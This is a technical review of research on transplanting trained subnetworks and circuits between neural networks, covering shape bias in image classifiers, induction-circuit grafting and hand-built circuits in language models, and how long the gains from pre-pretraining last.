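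Zhang and colleagues present this as a gain in data efficiency, since 213,000 images are 17% of the number used to train the pretrained ResNet18 and 1.5% of the number used for ViT-base. But the 213,000 exclude the images used to train the donors, 1.28 million for ResNet18 and 14.2 million for ViT-base, and the recipients can't be made without the donors. Anyone who has the donor can also use it directly, and using the recipient instead lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs from 95.4% to 80.7% for ResNet18 and from 97.1% to 83.4% for ViT-base.

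The recipient networks also lost some of the transplanted ability. The ResNet18 subnetwork scored 73.8% on mean-pooled images by itself, but the recipient containing it scored 55.6%. For ViT-base, the score fell from 76.1% to 66.0%. The copied weights were frozen, so the new weights must have interfered with them or made the network rely more on other features.

The image experiments also lack the random-subnetwork control used in arithmetic, which showed that any selection of the donor's weights helped. Transplanting a random 15% of a pretrained ResNet18 might likewise produce part of the recipient's advantage over training from scratch. An even better comparison would be a subnetwork of the same size selected for its accuracy on ordinary photographs. If it improved ordinary accuracy but not mean-pooled accuracy, the gain in mean-pooled accuracy would be specific to the shape subnetwork.

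### Choosing shape over texture

Mean-pooled images test whether a network can classify objects without texture. To test which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, Zhang and colleagues used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with an elephant's skin. They report "accuracy", the share of images that a network classifies by shape, and "robustness", the share that it doesn't classify by texture.

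Robustness is misleading because it also rises when a network's answer matches neither cue, such as when it calls the dog with elephant skin a knife. A network that guessed at random among the 16 classes would score about 94%. This explains why ResNet18 had a robustness of 75.3% when trained from scratch and only 56.0% when pretrained, although the pretrained network recognised more of the shapes.

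A better measure of preference considers only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

The researchers don't report the last column below, which is calculated from the published figures. The share of texture answers is 100% minus robustness. For the ResNet18 recipient, 27.1% of answers matched the shape and 100 − 77.4 = 22.6% matched the texture, so shape answers made up 27.1/49.7 = 54.5% of the two combined.

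| Network | Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Subtask Induction | 27.1% | 22.6% | 54.5% |
| | From scratch | 15.9% | 24.7% | 39.2% |
| | Pretrained, new final layer | 18.9% | 44.0% | 30.0% |
| | Pretrained, further training on both kinds of image | 18.9% | 44.7% | 29.7% |
| ViT-base | Subtask Induction | 20.0% | 27.9% | 41.8% |
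| | From scratch | 12.1% | 29.7% | 28.9% |
| | Pretrained, new final layer | 28.5% | 26.2% | 52.1% |
| | Pretrained, further training on both kinds of image | 15.0% | 35.3% | 29.8% |

The transplant seems to have changed ResNet18's preference. The shape share rose from 30.0% in the pretrained network to 54.5% in the recipient. Guessing could also have moved the share towards 50%, and half of the recipient's answers matched neither cue. But guessing wouldn't explain why the recipient gave more shape answers in total than any other ResNet18.

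The ViT recipient favoured shape more than a ViT trained from scratch did, but less than its donor did. It still did better than the donor on mean-pooled images. A network can evidently become better at recognising objects without texture and still rely on texture when it is present. The evidence that Subtask Induction gives a network a preference for shape is therefore mixed for the ViT and good for the other architecture.

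### Other ways to add the same bias

Data augmentation adds altered examples to the training set to make the unwanted cue less useful. In this experiment, further training with mean-pooled images raised ResNet18's accuracy on them only from 36.8% to 38.3%, and lowered ViT-base's from 57.3% to 35.1%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method is more reliable, and cite earlier studies in which augmentation failed.

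The comparison put augmentation at a disadvantage, however. Mean-pooled images made up only 7% of the mixture, so a network could reach a low loss while largely ignoring them, whereas the mask was trained only on mean-pooled images, for 100 passes through the data. De Moura Matos and colleagues had to give counterexamples 90% of the total weight to correct a reliance on colour, and similar weighting might have made augmentation much more effective here.

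Meta-learning needs many related tasks, whereas Subtask Induction needs one trained donor and a dataset for the subtask. Subtask Induction's developers describe it as simpler and less compute-intensive, which is plausible when a donor already exists, but they didn't compare the two methods experimentally. Meta-learning has the advantage of working with any architecture, and Bencomo and colleagues demonstrated it with four. Subtask Induction copies weights position by position, so the donor and recipient must have the same architecture.

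*Training the Untrainable* (2024) avoids this restriction by aligning a target network with a guide, and Subramaniam and colleagues later did the same. A trained guide can transfer what it has learned as well as the biases of its architecture. But the target inherits the guide's representations more generally, which is a disadvantage if the guide has learned a shortcut. A mask can in principle transfer the useful part without the shortcut.

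Transplanting a useful subtask requires knowing which one it is and building a dataset that isolates it. Building Mean-pooled ImageNet required a large segmentation model and an explicit theory of what the classifiers were doing wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future methods could divide the donor network into parts without supervision and then transplant some of them. They call their method a proof of concept and warn against applying it directly to societal biases in real systems. A classifier for job applications, for example, would need a subtask that identifies relevant qualifications without also encoding the protected characteristic. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) later also applied transplants to ordinary text, grafting attention heads into a language model.

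### Compact circuits and spare neurons

How much a learned circuit helps with a new task can also depend on how many neurons it occupies. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 and then on subtraction. Some of the networks concentrated addition in part of a 256-neuron layer, while others spread it over nearly the whole layer. Both kinds of network added numbers by representing each one as an angle on a circle and adding the angles.

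The researchers estimated the number of neurons in use from the size of each neuron's outgoing weights, a:

effective number = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_n)² / (a₁² + a₂² + … + a_n²).

If four neurons have outgoing weights of size 1, 1, 0 and 0, the effective number is 2²/2 = 2. Ordinary training produced an effective number of about 154. Weight decay, a common penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, had left about 84 of the 256 neurons nearly unused because their gradients were too small to counteract it. To spread the circuit across more neurons, the researchers rescaled each neuron's gradient to the same length without changing its direction. The effective number rose to about 254.

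Networks with concentrated circuits took 640 epochs to reach 90% accuracy on subtraction, compared with 1,540 for networks with distributed circuits and 1,410 for networks trained from scratch. Learning addition first helped only if the circuit was concentrated. The distributed networks were slightly worse at addition (97.6% accuracy against 99.8%), but this probably doesn't explain the difference in speed. When the researchers took networks that had already learned addition and trained copies of each further to have either concentrated or distributed circuits, the concentrated copies still adapted faster, in 608 epochs against 1,052.

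A further experiment removed the nearly unused neurons before training on new tasks. The table gives the number of epochs needed to reach 90% accuracy.

| New task, modulo 31 | Concentrated | Concentrated, without unused neurons | Distributed | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − b | 652 | 1,204 | 1,480 | 1,300 |
| a + b + 7 | 204 | 204 | 224 | 1,356 |
| ab | 1,940 | 2,324 | 1,988 | 1,148 |

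For subtraction, the unused neurons accounted for about two-thirds of the advantage. The network could use them to build new combinations of the angles without disturbing the old ones. Adding 7 to the sum only requires the later weights to map the existing result to a different output, so spare neurons made no difference. Multiplication doesn't use the same angles, and learning addition first made the network slower to learn it.

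Sager and colleagues trained the whole network on each new task and didn't transplant a subnetwork, so their result doesn't show that concentrated circuits make better transplants. Spare capacity mattered most in their experiments, but a recipient network in Subtask Induction already has plenty because most of its weights are new, so it might gain little from having more.

Even when donors solve the same task by the same method, the size of the subnetwork available to transplant depends partly on how they were trained. In networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, Sager and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal did the least harm, and stopped before accuracy fell below 95%. This left an average of 73 neurons after ordinary training and 171 after training with equal gradients. Transplanting subnetworks from both kinds of donor into identical recipients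 would show whether the smaller one gives a stronger bias.

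## Transplanting circuits into language models

Ordinary text has no subtask as well defined as multiplying two numbers, so researchers who want to bias what a language model learns rarely start from a chosen subnetwork. Instead, they train the whole model briefly on other data, often artificial, and then on ordinary text. They call the first stage pre-pretraining because it comes before the main training, known as pretraining. If pre-pretraining helps, they can look for the parts of the model responsible for the improvement and transplant only those.

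### A first stage on brackets

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, pre-pretrained models on four formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules:

- nested brackets of one type, such as ((()))
- nested brackets of several types, such as ([{}])
- Shuffle-Dyck, in which every bracket must close but different types may cross, such as ([{])}
- copying, such as 123123

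They expected a formal language to help if it had nested dependencies, as sentences do, and if a transformer could learn its rule well enough to apply it to longer strings. Shuffle-Dyck meets both requirements and worked best. A model with 160 million parameters did best with 500 training steps on brackets before 10,000 steps on web text, and training on brackets for much longer did harm. Training first on copying didn't lower the loss on text, and training first on random strings raised it. Artificial strings with the same frequencies of single brackets, pairs and triples as Shuffle-Dyck, but without its rule, helped less than Shuffle-Dyck did.

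The largest model had a billion parameters and trained on 1.63 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). When it trained first on about 0.03 billion tokens of brackets, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, about 33% fewer.

To test whether the model still used what it had learned from brackets, Hu and colleagues borrowed the pruning method that Bhaskar and colleagues had used to find shared heads in BERT. At the end of the first stage, they trained a mask that kept half of the attention heads and preserved performance on brackets. After the model had trained on text, they applied the same mask, replacing the other heads with their average outputs. The model predicted text and recognised grammatical sentences better with the kept heads than with the other half or with random sets of the same size.

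The researchers fixed the mask before the model had seen any text, so the search couldn't have created the model's language ability, which is a common problem with learned masks. But the result shows only that the same heads still matter, and they may no longer do the same thing. The first stage might have left them with easily trained weights that later training put to a new use. The kept heads also performed worse than the full model, especially on questions of word form, so the model had come to rely on other heads too.

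### Moving only the attention layers or the MLPs

Moving trained parts into a new model is a more direct test of what they contribute. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on simple procedures, such as repeating a string or removing duplicate tokens from it. They then copied either the attention layers or the MLPs into an otherwise randomly initialized model and trained the whole model on a new task.

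In one task, the model saw 30 pairs of symbols and had to name the symbol paired with a given one. A model that inherited all its weights from a donor trained to repeat strings was 18.8% accurate. A model that inherited only the donor's attention layers was 99.0% accurate, so inheriting the other weights had lowered accuracy. The MLPs were more useful than the attention layers for adding numbers with their digits reversed.

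Shinnick and colleagues also shuffled the transferred weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. This sharply reduced the benefit for recall and addition. Part of the benefit remained for sorting and for predicting ordinary text, so some of what looks like transferred computation may instead be an effect of the weights' sizes.

Parts from different donor models can work together. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) combined attention layers from a model trained to remove duplicates with MLPs from one trained to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes by a fixed rule. After further training, the combined model averaged 89% on four tasks, compared with 81% when starting from the best single donor and 57% when starting from random weights.

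They also trained larger models on ordinary text and code. After 2.1 million tokens of procedural data, a model needed only 55% as much web text to reach the same loss. When they kept only the MLPs from the first stage, it needed 42%. For computer code without comments, keeping only the attention layers worked better.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about web text in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. Their first stage used grids of cells that a small random network updates step by step, with a new network for each sequence. Resetting the attention layers after this stage did the most harm on both web text and code, and on web text the models did better without the inherited MLPs. The disagreement may come from the data, since Jiang and colleagues used sequences of at most 128 tokens, while those of Lee and colleagues ran to 2,048 and required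 the model to infer a new rule each time.

Evidence about a whole layer type can't settle the matter, because a layer type contains too many possible mechanisms. Lee and colleagues found a more specific clue. After the first stage, their models had 22 times as many attention heads that help continue repeated patterns as random models did.

### The induction circuit

Such heads form the second half of the induction circuit. Suppose a text begins "a b c a b". The circuit predicts "c" in three steps:

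1. At "c", a previous-token head attends one position back and records in the residual stream that "b" came before.
2. At the final "b", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position whose record matches the current token, which is the position of "c".
3. The induction head copies "c" to the final position, where the model predicts it.

The circuit matches tokens only by identity, so it works on any repeated sequence, including a meaningless one.

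*What Survives the Reset*, from November 2026, tests whether this circuit explains why a first stage of training helps. The researchers trained 12-layer donors with 127 million parameters on English, German or Turkish text, on Shuffle-Dyck, or on English with every word replaced by its part of speech. They then replaced the embeddings, the output layer and the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) with new ones, and trained the donors on new English text. Copied embeddings may have supplied much of the benefit in the arithmetic version of Subtask Induction, but they can't have done so here because none were kept.

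The experiments measured success by perplexity. A perplexity of 70 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 70 equally likely tokens. After 10 million words of English, the best donors whose first stage was English lowered perplexity by 45%, compared with 35% for German, 37% for Turkish, 20% for parts of speech and 11% for Shuffle-Dyck. Knowledge of English can't account for most of the improvement, since Turkish provided most of the same benefit.

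To detect the circuit, the researchers gave models 128 random tokens and then the same tokens again. They measured how much attention each head paid, from a token in the second copy, to the token that had followed it in the first. The English donor's advantage peaked at about 30% while only the model with a first stage had induction heads. It shrank as the randomly started model formed its own, between about 15 and 30 million words. (The timing comes from a single longer run, so the peak differs from the 45% above.)

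The researchers also trained the same donor three times on English text, with different embeddings and data orders. The sets of induction heads in these runs overlapped heavily, with an average intersection over union of 0.83. The overlap was 0 for a randomly initialized model trained three times from the same starting weights. Training on text evidently reused the donor's induction heads instead of forming new ones elsewhere. The Shuffle-Dyck donor had no induction heads, and its smaller advantage peaked before any model had them.

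### Grafting and re-drawing

This timing is only a correlation, so the researchers intervened in two ways. In grafting, they copied chosen parts of the English donor into an otherwise random model. In re-drawing, they gave those parts new random weights and kept the rest of the donor. They then trained each model on 30 million words of English. The table shows the share of the full donor's gain that each model kept, where 0% matches a random start and 100% matches the donor.

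| Parts chosen | Grafted into a random model | Re-drawn in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Full circuit: layer 0, two previous-token heads, four induction heads | 79% | 6% |
| Layer 0 and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| Layer 0 alone | 14% | 30% |
| The six circuit heads without layer 0 | 15% | 59% |
| Six random heads without layer 0 | −12% | 97% |

The graft includes all of layer 0, the model's first layer. The random heads came from the same layers as the circuit heads.

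The grafting results are strong evidence for the circuit. Adding the circuit heads to layer 0 raised the share by 65 percentage points, while adding the random heads raised it by 23. Both sets came from the same trained donor, so if the gain came only from the donor's weights being easier to train, the choice of heads should have made little difference.

Only part of the drop to 6% is specific to the circuit. Re-drawing layer 0 alone reduced the share to 30%, and re-drawing six random heads as well reduced it to 28%, so the circuit heads account for only about the last 22 points. When the researchers re-drew just the six circuit heads, the donor kept 59% of its gain, perhaps because its intact layer 0 helped it form new ones quickly.

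The six heads do little without layer 0 because they depend on its signals. Three heads in layer 0 copy each token's identity into the residual stream. The layer's MLP adds a constant at every position, which previous-token heads use to attend by position regardless of the tokens. Setting the MLP's output to zero in the donor reduced the main previous-token head's attention to the preceding token from 0.99 to 0.03. Fixing the output at its average instead brought it back up to 1.00, so the head needs only the constant from the MLP.

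Transplanting a single attention head can improve a model that already produces the inputs the head needs. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) copied one head from a late stage of a language model's training into the same model at an earlier stage, when it tended to favour wrong answers on a test. In models with 160 million to a billion parameters, this closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the two stages. The earlier model had presumably already developed the signals that the head takes as input, which a model with random weights lacks.

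*What Survives the Reset* chose its heads by attention scores instead of training a mask. The heads were not selected for improving perplexity, so the gain can't be an artifact of selecting for it. But the selection is coarse. The graft has 9.7 million parameters, or 7.7% of the model, and by the published dimensions nearly nine-tenths of them are in layer 0. Training a mask over the weights might show that most of that layer is unnecessary, and might also find the parts responsible for the missing 21% of the gain.

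### Building the circuit by hand

Grafted weights could carry knowledge of English along with the circuit. The donor had trained on 100 million words, and its first MLP has room to store much more than a constant. To rule this out, the researchers built the circuit by hand in a random model. They measured some properties of the donor, such as how strongly its heads attend to particular positions and how large the MLP's constant is. They then constructed weights with similar properties, without copying any from the donor.

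The hand-built circuit has four parts:

1. Three heads in layer 0 attend to the current token and write its identity into one set of directions in the residual stream.
2. The MLP in layer 0 adds the constant.
3. Two previous-token heads use the constant to attend one position back, and write that token's identity into a second set of directions.
4. Four induction heads compare the current token with the identities in the second set, and copy the token at the position that matches.

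The third part has to find the preceding position without any help from the words. In this architecture, a head splits its signals into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with position, at a speed θ that differs from pair to pair. If the signals are otherwise constant, each pair adds

A · cos(θd − φ)

to the score of a token d positions back, and the designer can choose A and φ. Setting φ equal to θ makes this A · cos(θ(d − 1)), which is largest at d = 1. For A = 10 and θ = 1, tokens one, two and three positions back score 10, 5.4 and −4.2. The slowest pairs barely rotate over short distances, so they can subtract about the same amount from every score. Subtracting 5.4 leaves 4.6, 0 and −9.6, and the head attends to the preceding token. A single pair would return to its peak about six positions later, so the circuit uses eight pairs with different speeds.

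Before any training, the four induction heads already had attention scores of 0.74 to 0.81. After 30 million words, the median perplexity over three runs was 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for a random start. The hand-built circuit's share of the gain was therefore

(88.4 − 70.5) / (88.4 − 70.9) = 102%.

The hand-built model separates the effect of the circuit's function from that of any knowledge that might have carried over in the donor's weights. It had the function but none of those weights, and it did as well as the donor. The researchers also kept the altered weights at the scale of ordinary random ones, so scale is unlikely to explain the result. A useful further control would be a hand-built circuit with one fault, such as previous-token heads that attend two positions back. If that helped as much, the gain would have to come from something other than completing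 repeated patterns.

The hand-built circuit recovered 102% of the donor's gain, but the grafted circuit recovered only 79%, so the 102% doesn't prove that the circuit accounts for everything the donor gained. The hand-built circuit may do better because it was designed for new embeddings, whereas the donor's first layer had adapted to embeddings that no longer exist. If so, the donor and the hand-built model reached the same perplexity for partly different reasons.

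Shinnick and colleagues had asked whether researchers could write such structures directly into a model's starting weights, since generating millions of training examples from a simple rule seems wasteful. That is possible for this circuit, but the designers first had to measure a trained donor model.

### How long the advantage lasts

The next table compares donors that had a first stage of 100 million words with models that had none. The percentages are calculated from the published perplexities. Each row used its own tokenizer, so perplexities from different rows aren't comparable.

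| Words of English in the second stage | Random start | English donor | Shuffle-Dyck donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 250.4 | 137.5 (−45%) | 242.6 (−3%) |
| 30 million | 90.2 | 70.9 (−21%) | 82.9 (−8%) |
| 100 million | 46.6 | 45.3 (−3%) | 44.9 (−4%) |
| 300 million | 33.2 | 32.9 (−1%) | 32.2 (−3%) |

By 300 million words, the English donor's advantage is no larger than the variation between runs, and Shuffle-Dyck has become the better first stage. Only one Shuffle-Dyck donor shows this reversal, though it beat the English donor in all three runs. The other four, which had shorter first stages, ended within about 1% of a random start.

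A first stage can also do harm. Donors trained on only a million words of English, German or Turkish raised perplexity by 24% to 51% after 10 or 30 million words of second-stage training. The researchers don't know why.

The English donor's advantage fades because any model of this kind soon learns an induction circuit from text. The transplanted circuit is hardly an inductive bias in the strict sense, because it only lets a model use a solution earlier than it would have found it by itself. The researchers tested grafts and the hand-built circuit only at 30 million words, so it is only an inference from the full donor that their advantage fades too.

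Starting weights might have a more lasting effect when a model can solve a task in several ways. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, found that the starting weights of simplified transformers determine which of several competing induction circuits the model learns. If a transplanted circuit reliably determined this outcome, that would be better evidence of an implanted bias than a temporary drop in perplexity.

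### Seeds, starting weights and compute

Other researchers doubt that pre-pretraining helps reliably. Hu and colleagues got their 33% saving from a single run. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the experiment with six European languages, two tokenizers, three model sizes and two kinds of bracket language, each with 64 or 128 types of bracket. They ran each setup three times with different random seeds.

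For the smallest models, this gave 48 combinations of natural language, bracket language and tokenizer. Twenty helped in all three runs, six hurt in all three, and 22 helped in some runs and hurt in others. English did best, with gains in all three runs for seven of its eight combinations. Only nested brackets of 128 types, with one of the tokenizers, helped in every run for all six languages.

Chance probably doesn't explain the grafting paper's main result. Its three randomly initialized models ended with perplexities between 86.0 and 92.4, and its three hand-built models ended between 70.1 and 71.3. But all six models had the same architecture and size and learned English in the second stage, so they don't show how well the circuit would work across the range that Riazhskykh and colleagues tested.

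Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, raise a different problem, which is that the benefit of a first stage can disappear when the starting embeddings are scaled better. They reproduced an experiment by Lee and colleagues and found that a first stage on cellular automata lowered perplexity by 5.4%. Reducing the scale of the random starting embeddings from 1 to 0.02, with no other change, lowered the perplexity of the model without a first stage by 9.0%. At the smaller scale, results with and without the first stage were indistinguishable.

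A poor starting scale can't explain why a donor's circuit heads help so much more than random heads from the same layers. It could still make the head start look larger or longer, because the researchers tuned the learning rate of their random models but don't report tuning the scale of the starting weights. With better starting weights, a random model might form its own induction circuit sooner.

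Stern and colleagues also found that when they chose the best scheme for setting the starting weights for every method, brackets and automata still helped models that trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not models that trained on a billion. This fits the fading advantage in *What Survives the Reset*, where 100 million words is about 141 million tokens.

Those comparisons gave pre-pretrained models extra computation. When Stern and colleagues held total computation fixed, they never found that artificial data beat ordinary text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, models predicted new text better if they used the whole budget to train repeatedly on those tokens than if they used 1%, 5% or 10% of it on artificial data. A model with 881 million parameters and a budget of 50 billion tokens also gained nothing from a first stage of training on artificial data.

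The same objection applies to the English donor, which trained on 100 million words to help a model that then saw 30 million. Someone with that much English text could use it in the main training. A German or Turkish donor is more practical, since it could help a model learn a language with little text. The hand-built circuit avoids the objection almost entirely because, once designed, it needs no first stage.

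Stern and colleagues suspect that models forget what the first stage taught them. They tracked performance on brackets, automata and computer code, and each started to decline as soon as training on text began. Making these data 5% of every batch throughout training prevented the decline but didn't clearly improve performance on text.

But a model can lose the ability to predict brackets and still keep heads that formed while it was learning them, as the pruning results of Hu and colleagues suggest. In *What Survives the Reset*, the induction heads that reappeared in every run were exactly the ones the English donor had formed in its first stage. The same was true of the donor trained only on parts of speech, a kind of data that never appeared again. Attention scores and ablations are therefore better than performance on the old data for testing whether a circuit has survived.

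### Gains that last longer

Some gains seem to outlast the period in which a random model learns its own induction circuit. Lee and colleagues report that the benefit of automata persisted over 98 billion tokens in a model with 3 billion parameters. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested Shuffle-Dyck in models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. At the three smaller sizes, it raised the average score on ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 points in nine of twelve combinations of model size and training text. A first stage on ordinary text made almost no difference. At 3 billion parameters, Shuffle-Dyck reduced the later training needed by at least 21 billion tokens.

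These results don't directly contradict those of Stern and colleagues, who mainly measured how well models predict text. Stern and colleagues point out that Yamaguchi and colleagues don't claim an improvement on that measure and didn't vary the starting weights. Most of the configurations also had only one run, which is a weakness because Riazhskykh and colleagues often saw gains change sign with the seed.

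Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent link between the gains and grammar, although Hu and colleagues had proposed one. Benchmark scores rose only after first stages that made models better at retrieving words from much earlier in the text. Induction circuits can also retrieve earlier words, but they probably aren't what Shuffle-Dyck provides. In *What Survives the Reset*, the Shuffle-Dyck donor formed no induction heads in its first stage, and its model developed them no earlier than a random one did. The donor must have passed on something else, and grafting parts of such a donor into random models could help identify it.
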